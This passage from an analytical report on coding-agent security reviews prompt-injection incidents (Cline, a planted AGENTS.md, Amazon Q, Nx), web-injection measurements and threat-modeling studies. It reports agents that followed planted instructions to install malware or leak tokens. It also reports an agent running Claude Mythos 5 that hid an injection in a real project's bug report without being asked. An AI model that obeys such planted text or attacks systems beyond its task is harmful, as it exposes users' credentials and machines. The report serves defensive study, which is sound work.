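In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered the deleted January 28 bug report from a public archive of GitHub activity. The account that filed it had a name similar to that of GitHub's own automation, and the injection closely followed Khan's. Khan had tested the technique on a public copy of the project, where the account's owner could have found it. Khan says the account isn't his.

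Somebody therefore tried the injection on the real project, but the evidence that it worked is indirect. The release jobs that failed a few days later showed traces typical of a tool Khan had published for attacks on shared storage. The anonymous sender of the February 10 message claimed to have working credentials for two registries, including npm, and a week later someone used the npm credential. Cline had removed the vulnerable agent soon after Khan's post, so anyone who learned of the flaw from the post would have had little time to steal the credential the same way.

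No public record links the account to the February release or shows Claude running the planted command on Cline's own system. Bargury, who investigated with the help of an AI tool, attributes the whole attack to the account with high confidence. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the exact method of the theft has not been publicly confirmed, and AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* says an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the injection. The attacker very likely gained access through the injection, but this is an inference.

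The intruder may have been a bug hunter. A day earlier, the same account had tested a different type of flaw in a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters to attack. Bargury takes this and the choice of OpenClaw as signs that the release was a demonstration.

People also disagree about how to describe the harm. Cline's post-mortem says "no malicious code was delivered", while OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, is titled "Malicious code in cline". The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs, who considers the impact low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the release didn't start its background service. Still, up to a few thousand machines received a powerful agent that their owners hadn't asked for. Cline found no evidence that the release had exposed users' data.

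The harm was small mainly because of what the intruder chose to install. The intruder could have used the same credential to send malware to everyone who downloaded the release. Khan had also warned that the flaw exposed credentials for Cline's editor extensions, which can update automatically. Cline replaced those credentials before anyone misused them.

### A planted file in a Downloads folder

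In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported an attempt with a more clearly criminal purpose. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes how the company traced an alert to a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file had the name that some coding agents look for to find a project's standing instructions. Most of it resembled ordinary engineering notes, but near the end it contained instructions for the agent to install a package from a known malware campaign.

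Forever says it blocked the installation before any code ran, so the agent had apparently begun to comply. The company couldn't determine how the file got there. It demonstrated that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and the news site BleepingComputer confirmed that this worked in several browsers, but nobody has shown that the attacker used this method. The attack also requires the user to start an agent in the Downloads folder. Forever says about half of its customers do so, but David could not check that figure.

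In Forever's own tests, the attacker's file got Codex to run the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those runs used a harmless substitute, and the company ran the real package only once. The company wrote a different file for Claude Code, and that file exposed a login token in about half of the tests. Because the two rates come from different attacks, they don't show how much safer one product is than the other. Both attacks, like the AIShellJack attacks, relied on files that agents trust.

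The details of the original incident come only from Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents. It's also unclear how much damage the package would have done on that computer. The planted instructions relied on a macOS feature, but the campaign David links to the package delivers malware to Windows systems.

### Amazon Q and Nx

In July 2025 an outsider got a destructive prompt into an official release of Amazon Q's extension for VS Code. The prompt was an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error had stopped it from running and that no customer resources were affected. This was an attempted prompt injection, since the attacker's words were meant to steer an AI system, but the attacker delivered them by compromising Amazon's release process rather than by planting them in text the agent would read while working.

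In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. These ran conventional malware as soon as a developer installed them. If the machine had Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, the malware started that tool with its permission checks turned off and used it to search for files worth stealing. Many developers lost credentials. The attack was malware that used AI tools, since the attackers' code was already running on those machines and could have done the search itself.

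| Case | Type of attack | Did an agent follow planted text? | Known harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Injection inside a compromised release | No, according to Amazon | None reported |
| Nx, August 2025 | Malware that used AI tools | Not needed | Stolen credentials |
| Cline, January–February 2026 | Injection, then theft of a credential | Very likely | Unwanted software in about 4,000 downloads |
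| Forever Security, October 2026 | Injection in an instruction file | Apparently, until blocked | None reported |

Nx did the most damage of the four, and it is the one that wasn't a prompt injection.

### Instructions planted on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and two colleagues checked 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases that suggest an injection, then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. This measurement is unusually useful because they report how many pages they searched.

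Site owners had written about 80% of these themselves, often to interfere with programs that collect their content. Two additional search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, some of which had more than one purpose:

| Purpose | Injections |
| --- | --- |
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
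| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtaining confidential data | 13 |

Nine of the last 13 were attempts to extract the AI system's standing instructions, and only four were attempts to extract other secrets. Another 157 injections, included in the first row, contained harmful commands, such as deleting a database.

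The researchers also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized pages containing injections. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, but was 0.2–1.1% when the page kept its structure. A summarizer can't run commands, so these rates don't apply directly to coding agents, but they suggest that most injections on the web today are fairly weak.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the same public archive. It found pranks, advertising and a small number of attempts at data theft, but little sign of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Some pages contained instructions for an agent to delete all the files on its user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. Google didn't publish the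 underlying counts, and if they were small, a few extra pages could account for much of the rise.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming picture. It says attackers are actively using web-based injection and describes 12 cases, including pages that tried to make agents buy shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to the page's owner. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the intents it recorded, compared with about 1% for harmful commands in Khodayari and Acharya's collection. Part of the gap is probably because Unit 42 drew on its own security monitoring, while Khodayari and Acharya used a general crawl of the web.

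Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has limited information about which attacks work. Its most prominent case is a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed ad reviewer.

Other security companies have reported attempts to steal money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by Zscaler, one of which disguised a payment scam as software documentation, which coding agents read as part of their work. The attackers also pushed their pages up the search rankings, so an agent could be much more likely to encounter one than the pages' share of the web suggests.

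Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought identical texts on several sites pointed to organized tools. But identical wording is weak evidence of organized crime, because Khodayari and Acharya found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and many of those came from site owners protecting their content.

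Google's scan and Khodayari and Acharya's both began by searching for known phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Such a search could easily miss the file that Forever found, which read like engineering notes, and could also miss Willison's example of a malicious setup step in a package's documentation. The injections found in these studies were therefore unsophisticated partly because of the search method.

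### Thirty-six promptware cases

In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), Brodt, Feldman and colleagues argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages. The attacker gets text into the model's context, overcomes its safety training, explores the system, makes the instructions persist, controls them remotely, spreads to other systems, and achieves the attack's goal. An attack can skip some stages.

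They then list 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and record the stages each one reached:

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 (71%) |

The number of longer attacks roughly doubled between the last two periods, mostly because the list contains more cases. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, so the table is better evidence of which attacks researchers have learned to carry out than of how often criminals use them.

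Seven of the 21 most recent cases involved coding assistants. The ones the paper discusses are disclosed flaws and demonstrations, including one in which GitHub Copilot added a backdoor that could pass human review. They are useful for threat modeling because they show what an attacker could achieve, but the seven cases are not evidence of seven actual victims.

Brodt and colleagues put a figure on only one loss, the $47,000 that someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to release from a cryptocurrency wallet in November 2024. Freysa is a doubtful example of a victim, because it was a public game in which players paid for the chance to talk the agent out of its prize money. The winner messaged the agent directly, so this was not an indirect injection, and Freysa was not a coding agent.

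### What a small count can rule out

A short list of victims could mean that attacks rarely work, that few people try them, or that successful ones go unnoticed. To see how much the last possibility matters, suppose that no theft from users of some product has become public, and that each theft had an independent chance *d* of becoming public. The reasoning behind the 95% bound for the 720 failed attacks also gives a rough upper limit on the number of thefts, *N*:

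*N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d)*

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Thefts compatible with complete silence |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | About 4 |
| 10% | About 28 |
| 1% | About 298 |

The absence of reported thefts is good evidence that there haven't been thousands, even if only one in a hundred would become public, but at that rate it can't rule out a few hundred. Turning such a limit into a rate of theft also requires a denominator, such as the number of users. Three hundred thefts would be a rate of 3% among ten thousand users but only 0.03% among a million. Even if we knew the number of users, we wouldn't know how many of their agents had ever read a hostile text.

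The Cline incident shows how easily a theft could stay hidden. The suspicious bug report was closed and retitled within minutes, and its contents survived only in an outside archive. Khan noticed the failed release jobs because he was checking them for signs of an attack. On February 11 Cline correctly reported that its audit had found no unauthorized releases, but someone still had a working credential. If that person had kept it or quietly sold it, the public might never have learned of the theft.

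Companies often have little obligation to report such cases. Data breach laws mostly concern personal information, so a company that loses an access key and replaces it may not have to disclose anything. A company that does announce a theft may not know or say whether an agent was involved. Databases of AI incidents rely heavily on public reports, so they have the same gaps.

Attackers may also have easier options. Google Cloud describes a project file that leads to malicious code running after a developer opens the folder in an editor such as VS Code, and links it to a known group of attackers. This method doesn't require prompt injection. In Google's view, attackers weigh effort against the likely gain, and until recently injection was difficult and the AI systems it reached often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated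 as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

An accident in July 2026 gave some idea of how attacks could be automated. Willison discusses a report by Britain's AI Security Institute about a cybersecurity test in which an agent running Claude Mythos 5 apparently mistook a real open-source project for part of its exercise. Among other things, the agent hid an injection in a bug report, aimed at any coding agent that might read it. The institute says the attempts failed and that it knows of no resulting harm. Nobody had asked the agent to attack that project, but a criminal could presumably tell a similar agent to do the same.

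### Willison's forecast

Willison predicted a Challenger disaster for coding agent security in 2026, but it is hard to judge whether the prediction has come true because he didn't specify how much harm would count. He repeated the forecast in August, basing it on how vulnerable coding agents are to prompt injection. A reasonable reading would require an attacker to hijack a coding agent and cause enough harm to change how the industry treats the risk.

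None of the cases above meets that standard. Cline comes closest, with an ignored warning, a very likely injection and a release that reached the public, but the damage was minor. It looks more like the seal damage on earlier shuttle flights than the loss of Challenger. Forever says it stopped its attack in time, and the Nx attack happened in 2025 and didn't involve an injection. On this evidence, the forecast had not come true by early December 2026.

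That conclusion is provisional because an attack from late 2026 might not become public until 2027. At Cline, about three weeks passed between the injected bug report and the release that revealed the theft.

If 2026 passes without a disaster, that would also be only limited evidence about the underlying danger. Someone who had put the chance of a disaster at 90% should become considerably less worried, but someone who had put it at 20% already expected a quiet year and has little reason to change their mind.

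### What each side can infer

Willison and Rehberger can attribute the small number of victims to a shortage of serious attackers. Google's scan supports this, since few of the injections it found used methods that researchers had published. If attackers adopt those methods and still mostly fail, this explanation will be much less convincing.

People who think layered defenses have made the risk small can point out that millions of people use coding agents and very few have reported a theft by injection. The low number of reports is reassuring only to the extent that capable attackers have tried. The Cline attack doesn't show whether layered defenses have made the risk small, because Cline's maintainers had approved the agent's commands in advance and auto mode wasn't checking them.

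The Cline case gives the permissions view its strongest support. Khan advised the maintainers to stop the triage agent from running commands or editing files, to keep shared storage out of the release process, and to publish test versions under a separate identity. The first two changes would have blocked the route he described even if the model were just as easy to fool. Forever's case fits this view less well, because installing packages is a normal part of a coding agent's work.

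## Whether threat modeling foresees real incidents

Adnan Khan told Cline about the flaw in its triage agent nearly seven weeks before someone published the unauthorized release. That is a clear case of foresight, but one warning that came true doesn't show how well threat modeling works. To judge the method, we also need to know how many of its warnings were never followed by an attack and how many attacks it missed. Khan's warning may also have helped bring about the attack, because whoever filed the injected bug report may have copied his test.

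Researchers can test threat modeling in three ways:

- They can compare the threats that analysts find with a list that experts have prepared.
- They can introduce threat modeling in an organization and see whether its security improves.
- They can compare the analysts' rankings with the attacks that follow.

Predictive validity is how well a method's judgments match what later happens, and only a comparison with later attacks measures it. Most experiments compare the judgments with an expert list instead, which researchers can do within weeks, without waiting for an attack.

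### Students and the STRIDE catalog

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a system that newspapers use to produce and sell online editions. The students drew a data flow diagram, worked through Microsoft's catalog of threats, and wrote up each threat they found. Ten teams analyzed a version with no security controls in the first two years of the study, and four teams analyzed a version with login and access controls in the third.

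| Average result | No security controls | Login and access controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of known threats missed | 64% | 69% |

Most of the threats the students reported were correct, but they missed about two thirds of those that applied. The hourly rates slightly overstate the method's productivity because they leave out the time spent writing up the threats. With that time included, the first ten teams found 0.9 correct threats per hour.

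Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that worked longer didn't find more. The students rated the method as fairly easy, and Scandariato and colleagues suspected that the students had little idea how much they had missed. A short list of threats from a beginner is therefore weak evidence that a system has few threats.

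### Two versions of STRIDE

An analyst can apply STRIDE to each component in a diagram or to each interaction between components. Katja Tuma and Riccardo Scandariato compared the two versions in a 2018 controlled experiment with 110 students. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, who worked mostly in pairs on a home monitoring system.

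| Experiment | Version | Correct threats per hour | Share of reported threats that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | By component | 4.35 | 62% |
| 2018 | By interaction | 3.27 | 58% |
| 2022 | By component | 2.5 | 40% |
| 2022 | By interaction | 3.57 | 43% |

The component version did slightly better in 2018 and slightly worse in 2022, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma defined the versions as equivalent if they differed by less than half a correct threat per hour and by less than five percentage points in accuracy. Their data couldn't show that the versions met either criterion, probably because the experiment had only 22 teams. The 2018 experiment did find a significant difference in the share of known threats that students caught, but the replication didn't measure this.

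Accuracy was low in 2022 partly because the marking was strict. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if the students hadn't described it or stated their assumptions, even if its location and category were right. One pair listed 70 threats and had 63 of them marked wrong.

### Seven practitioners at a vehicle maker

Professionals might do better than students. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues watched two teams of practitioners analyze a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, in which analysts list threats and then rank them. A team of four used a "risk-first" version, in which analysts decide which assets matter most and then look only for serious threats to those. Each team had two three-hour sessions.

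| | Ordinary STRIDE | Risk-first STRIDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threats reported | 27 | 13 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 |
| Correct and high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |

The risk-first team found all four of the ordinary team's high-priority threats and four more. Many of the ordinary team's entries had too little detail to use, such as "The phone can be hacked." The ordinary team also finished about an hour early, so it had time to look further.

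The study had only one team per method, so differences between the teams could come from the people as well as the method. The risk-first team had an extra member, and Tuma and colleagues acknowledge that team dynamics may explain some differences in how the teams worked.

Comparing the two lists gives a rough check on completeness without a full answer key. The teams found 19 different correct threats between them, six of which appeared on both lists. The ordinary team missed seven of the 19, and the risk-first team missed six, some of which its method told it to skip. Each team therefore missed about a third of what two small groups could find in a few hours, and there may have been other threats that neither noticed.

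### What an expert answer key can prove

Researchers can use an answer key to check whether an analyst missed threats that experts already knew about, but not whether missing them would ever have mattered. Scandariato and colleagues gave every catalog entry that a team missed the same weight, whether the omission was trivial or serious.

The researchers also built the key from the catalog that the students were using, so the study partly measures how thoroughly students work through a checklist. Two of the researchers marked the first two years' reports separately and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the threats. The marking was therefore consistent, but the key could still have left out threats.

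The automotive study comes closer to measuring what a company cares about because it separates important threats from minor ones. But a researcher assigned those priorities and industry experts checked them, and nobody compared them with what attackers later tried. If experts tend to overrate dramatic threats, a method that finds more of these threats will look better even if it doesn't predict more attacks.

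An expert's answer key leaves out the attacks that are hardest to foresee, because the expert hasn't thought of them either. If whoever wrote the key for the bug-triage agent had never heard of prompt injection, an analysis that ignored injection could get full marks. The reviewer in Schneider's example, who approved every component of a corporate assistant but missed the attack path through them, might also have scored well against a key organized by component.

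A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. A team that misses two thirds of the known threats is unlikely to anticipate new ones well, but finding them all shows only that the team knows what the experts know.

### New York City Cyber Command

The student study gives a little evidence that threat modeling changes what people ask for. Before using STRIDE, all four teams in the third year assumed that some kind of login would exist. Afterward, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and protection for passwords in transit. By then they had also spent many more hours thinking about the system, which could explain some of the improvement.

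For *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modeling at New York City Cyber Command in 2017 and tested its effect. The organization defends the city government's computer systems, and 25 of its 67 employees completed the study. None of the 25 had used a threat modeling method in their work before.

The researchers taught a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from nineteenth-century military strategy. An employee starts from the organization's goal and identifies the asset that everything else depends on. The employee then works out what that asset needs to function, how each need could fail, and who or what could cause the failure, and finally writes a defense plan. Each person took a one-hour class and then applied the method to their own job in a one-hour session. The analysis itself took 37 minutes on average.

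The 25 plans contained 147 proposed defenses. The employees said 33% of these were new, 31% improved on something the city already had, and 36% were already in place. Two senior leaders reviewed the plans and thought 24 of the 25 would address the threats they described. They considered 16 detailed enough to carry out immediately. To check the reviewers, the researchers had included a fake plan, which both leaders rejected.

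Within a week, six employees had turned a meeting-room wall into a board of urgent priorities, and the organization's leaders later formally adopted it to track the work. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 employees said they had put at least one of their defenses in place, and 20 used ideas from the method in their daily work.

By day 120, Cyber Command had introduced eight kinds of new controls. These included monthly checks of who had access to what, a second person's approval for changes to access rules, tests of backup servers, and checks on software updates from vendors. The researchers could measure the results of three:

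| New control | Result within 120 days |
| --- | --- |
| A second login step for 80 accounts | Stopped attempts to take over five privileged accounts |
| 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody had been monitoring | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A 24-hour trial in which 17 outside researchers looked for flaws | Found three unknown flaws in a public web server, which the city fixed |

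The login result is the most convincing. The logs recorded 3,749 failed logins, nearly all from employees who had forgotten their passwords. But someone abroad tried to get into seven privileged accounts. An ordinary limit on wrong passwords stopped two of those attempts. The other five failed only at the second login step, which suggests that the attacker already had the right passwords. Those accounts had no second step before the study, so adding one probably prevented real break-ins.

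The 541 intrusion attempts are harder to interpret. The sensors were installed on previously unmonitored machines, so there is no earlier count to compare with, and sensors on almost any large network will detect something. The engineer in charge said that all 541 could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but did not say that they would have.

The study had no control group because, Stevens and colleagues say, they were working in a live operation and couldn't run a comparative experiment. The participants were also volunteers, and their leaders followed up on the results. Perhaps any hour spent thinking about security would have worked as well, if management had promised to act on it. To test this, the researchers would have needed a second group with the same time and follow-up but no threat modeling method.

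Most of the recommendations were also standard advice. A consultant with a checklist would probably have suggested a second login step, so recommending one doesn't show much foresight. Stevens and colleagues reply that the city already followed federal, state and local security standards and still hadn't adopted these measures. That is a good argument that the exercise led the city to improve its security, but a weaker one that the employees could predict attacks.

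To judge the employees' predictions, we would also need to know where they failed. Employees had plans for power cuts, terrorist attacks and changes in city politics too. Stevens and colleagues report what the new defenses caught, but they don't assess the plans for dangers that never appeared or report which attacks got through.

### Severity scores and actual attacks

Ordinary software vulnerabilities are the best place to test rankings against outcomes, because companies record attempts to exploit them. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. EPSS is a machine-learning model whose scores change daily with new information, such as published attack code.

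Suppose a company uses one of these scores to draw up a list of flaws to fix. Two measures show how good the list is:

*Precision = exploited flaws on the list ÷ all flaws on the list*

*Recall = exploited flaws on the list ÷ all exploited flaws*

Low precision means the company wastes effort on flaws that nobody attacks. Low recall means attackers are using flaws missing from the company's list. A company can always get perfect recall by listing everything, so neither number means much without the other.

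Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* gives an example from March 2025 that covers about 239,000 flaws. One company fixes every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. Another uses EPSS, with a cutoff that catches about the same share of exploited flaws. The table adds a third company, which picks flaws at random until its list is as long as the CVSS list. The third company's results are calculated from the published figures.

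| How the company chooses | Share of all flaws on the list | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 50.7% | About 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS | 6% | 47% | About 75% |
| At random | 50.7% | About 4% | 50.7% |

The CVSS list includes half of all flaws and three quarters of the exploited ones, which is better than chance, but not by much. The EPSS list includes about as many exploited flaws and requires roughly an eighth of the work.

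A stricter CVSS cutoff doesn't solve the problem. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) reports an earlier test on 6,550 flaws, of which attackers had exploited 276, or about 4%. They had exploited 9.5% of the flaws with the maximum CVSS score of 10. A company that fixed only the flaws scored 10 would have missed 85% of the exploited ones.

CVSS was designed to measure severity, so treating its scores as forecasts is a mistake. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) add in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* that the CVSS base score, the only part that is widely available, can't reflect anything that happens after a flaw becomes public.

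### How accurate EPSS is now

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the current version of EPSS for June 2026. The company scores each version on how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1. On data from May 4, 2026, the new version scored 0.633 and the previous one 0.514. These are the developer's own results, since Empirical Security also produces the public EPSS scores, according to its *EPSS Models*.

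Jacobs and colleagues reported 0.779 for an older version of EPSS, on data from December 2022. The two tests used different data, and the record of attacks has since expanded to include malware and detections on individual computers, so the difference in scores doesn't mean EPSS has become worse.

EPSS scores are also meant to work as probabilities, so attackers should go on to exploit about 30% of the flaws with a score of 0.3. Jacobs and colleagues checked this with a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an attack and 0 for none. The older version scored 0.016, where 0 is perfect. But low scores are easy to get when attacks are rare. Only about 4% of flaws saw attacks that month, so a forecaster who said "4%" for every flaw would have scored about 0.040. EPSS was clearly better than that, but 0.016 is less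 impressive than it looks on its own.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, is more critical. It examined 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months. Fewer than 20% of those that later entered the US government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities had an EPSS score above 50% at any point beforehand. By contrast, the exploited flaws tended to have high CVSS scores.

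The finding is a useful warning against waiting for a high EPSS score before acting, but a 50% threshold is demanding. A flaw with a 20% chance of attack is about five times as likely to be attacked as the average one, and a company might sensibly fix it first. In the December 2022 data, EPSS matched the recall of CVSS at a cutoff of only about 9%. CVSS rates about half of all flaws highly, so its high ratings for exploited flaws are weak evidence that it predicts attacks.

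The two sides also count different outcomes. EPSS is trained on data from sensors that record any attempt to exploit a flaw, even if the attempt fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. The government catalog is far more selective, and in December 2022 it included only 5.9% of the flaws for which sensors detected activity that month. A forecast can therefore look good or bad depending on which record is used to check it.

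### What carries over to AI agents

EPSS depends on a large record of attacks. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million observations of exploitation activity, covering 12,243 flaws over six and a half years. The public record of real attacks on coding agents contains only a handful of confirmed or likely cases, far too few to train or test such a model.

The record would be hard to build even if attacks were common. Companies can pool their observations of an ordinary flaw because it has a CVE number, but vendors haven't always assigned one to flaws that involve prompt injection. Most of the sensors behind the older version of EPSS also look for known patterns, mainly in network traffic, so they could easily miss an unfamiliar injection, as could the web scans that searched for known phrases.

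The danger of an injection also varies more from user to user than the danger of a web server flaw, because it depends more on what the particular agent can reach. A web server flaw is much the same wherever people run that server, so other companies can treat an attack on one as a warning. EPSS does not account for a company's own controls, an omission that would matter even more for agents.

The difference between severity and likelihood does carry over. In the data from December 2022, only 6.1% of flaws with CVSS scores of 9.1 or more were exploited. Anthropic's rating of 9.4 for its flaw in Comment and Control is therefore a good reason to fix the flaw, but weak evidence that it will be attacked. Nor does a modest score justify a vendor in playing down a flaw, since two thirds of the exploited flaws in the same data scored below 9.1.

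Regular updating probably helps threat models too. EPSS became slightly less accurate in the two years after its third version was released, even though it kept taking in new data. A threat model that nobody has revised for two years has likely lost much more accuracy, especially if it describes an AI agent.

A threat model's forecast can also look wrong because maintainers acted on it. Suppose the maintainers of the triage agent foresee that a stranger could steal their access keys, so they move the keys to another machine. No theft follows, and the forecast looks like a false alarm. EPSS mostly avoids this problem because it counts attempts, so a flaw can still count as attacked after everyone has fixed it. Maintainers could do something similar by logging what planted text tries to make an agent do, which GitHub's logs at each trust boundary might allow.

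### Checking a catalog against incidents

A fair test of an agent threat catalog would compare the catalog as it stood on a certain date with the incidents that came afterward. People who hadn't written the catalog would decide whether any entry described each incident and count the entries that matched none.

The MITRE ATLAS analysts who studied OpenClaw worked backward from reported incidents to the catalog. Their work shows that the catalog has terms for what happened, which helps people who investigate attacks. It isn't evidence that the catalog's editors foresaw the incidents, because they can add a technique after someone has used it. OWASP's examples for six of its ten entries aren't evidence of foresight either, because they had already happened when the list came out.

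The Cline attack is closer to a real test because OWASP published its Top 10 in December 2025, before the injected bug report appeared on January 28. The entry on "agent goal hijack" describes the injection well. But prompt injection was already well known, and the entry is broad enough to fit almost any injection against an agent. Cline's maintainers wouldn't have learned from it that their agent shared storage with the release system.

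Khan's warning did identify that storage. A specific forecast is easier to get wrong, so it deserves more credit when it comes true, and maintainers can act on it more easily. However, Khan was examining one project's actual configuration, which a general catalog can't cover. A fair count must also include the many flaws that Rehberger and others have reported in coding agents that have not led to any known attack.

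### Whether organizations check their own threat models

An organization could run a small version of this test on itself by comparing its old threat models with its later incidents. Verreydt and colleagues interviewed security practitioners at seven large Dutch organizations, who didn't describe doing this regularly. The practitioners agreed that teams should revisit their threat models, but most teams rarely updated them. Whether anyone followed up on the results depended on the team and on the priorities of the person in charge of the product.

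The organizations faced several obstacles. Security staff were still working through a backlog of risky systems that had no threat model. Managers often didn't follow up, and some couldn't interpret the reports. None of the organizations had software that would prompt a new analysis when a system changed.

The practitioners also doubted that they could measure success. One said it was very hard to evaluate whether threat modeling helps "because you can't really measure security". Another called it "an article of faith". Most of the practitioners promote threat modeling at work and had good reason to mention any proof that it works, so their admission is fairly credible.

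As evidence, participants described one case in which a threat model made during the purchase of a system later prevented a specific ransomware attack. Such successes seem to have been rare, and an organization can't work out how often its threat models are right unless it also records their misses.

One participant suggested comparing a threat model with the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The comparison would show which weaknesses the analysts had missed and which of their assumptions were wrong. A penetration test is better than an answer key in that the testers have to make the attack work. But a test by hired experts working for a limited time doesn't show what criminals will choose to do.

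Two participants thought incident responders would be particularly useful in threat modeling sessions because they see which weaknesses attackers actually use. Responders rarely attended, and one participant said they didn't have the capacity. One organization sent them the finished threat models instead, which helps responders learn from the analysts but does less to help the analysts learn from real attacks.

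Infrequent checking is a bigger problem for a team that uses coding agents, because a vendor can change the product after the team has written its threat model. A team that analyzed Claude Code in July 2026 might have assumed that a person would approve each risky command. That assumption may have been wrong a month later, when auto mode became the default.

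## Whether analysts reach the same judgments

A threat model is hard to rely on if its result depends on who wrote it. Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who rate the same items independently give the same ratings. Researchers have measured it for several methods that security teams use, and the results vary widely.

### How agreement is measured

The simplest measure is the share of items that two people rate the same way. It can mislead when most items fall in one category. Suppose two analysts rate 100 threats as Medium or High, and each calls ten of them High:

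| | Second analyst: High | Second analyst: Medium | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First analyst: High | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| First analyst: Medium | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two analysts agree on 84 of the 100 threats. If each had picked ten threats at random to rate High, they would have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. They agree on only two of the 18 threats that at least one of them rated High.

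Chance-corrected statistics allow for this. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each analyst had called half the threats High and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would have been 0.68.

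Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is about 0.12 here. Statisticians estimate chance agreement in different ways. Gwet's AC1 uses a much lower estimate when one category dominates, and it is 0.80 for the same analysts.

Agreement on an ordered scale can also be measured with weighted statistics, which give partial credit for close ratings such as Medium and High. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 controls (60%) and were within one point of each other on 29. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights, which penalize small differences less.

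The two assessors disagreed mostly where a project's documentation described a control but no file showed that anything enforced it. People who assess coding agents will often face the same problem, for instance when the only evidence that an agent runs in a sandbox is its readme.

### 196 people who use CVSS at work

FIRST, the organization that maintains CVSS, intends a flaw to get the same score no matter who calculates it. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this with 196 people who used CVSS at work. They had used it for an average of 6.5 years, and half considered themselves advanced or expert users.

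Each person rated four of eight real flaws with CVSS version 3.1. Two of the eight were cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Another four were a SQL injection flaw, flaws in how Adobe Acrobat and Google Chrome handle PDF files, and a banking app's failure to check which server it was connected to. The last two were "security deficiencies", which cause no harm alone but make another attack easier: a server revealed its software version, and a router left out a protection for login cookies.

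A CVSS base score combines eight ratings. Wunder and colleagues focused on three that experienced users had called troublesome: Attack Vector (how close the attacker has to be), User Interaction (whether a victim has to do something), and Scope (whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component). They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread expected from random answers.

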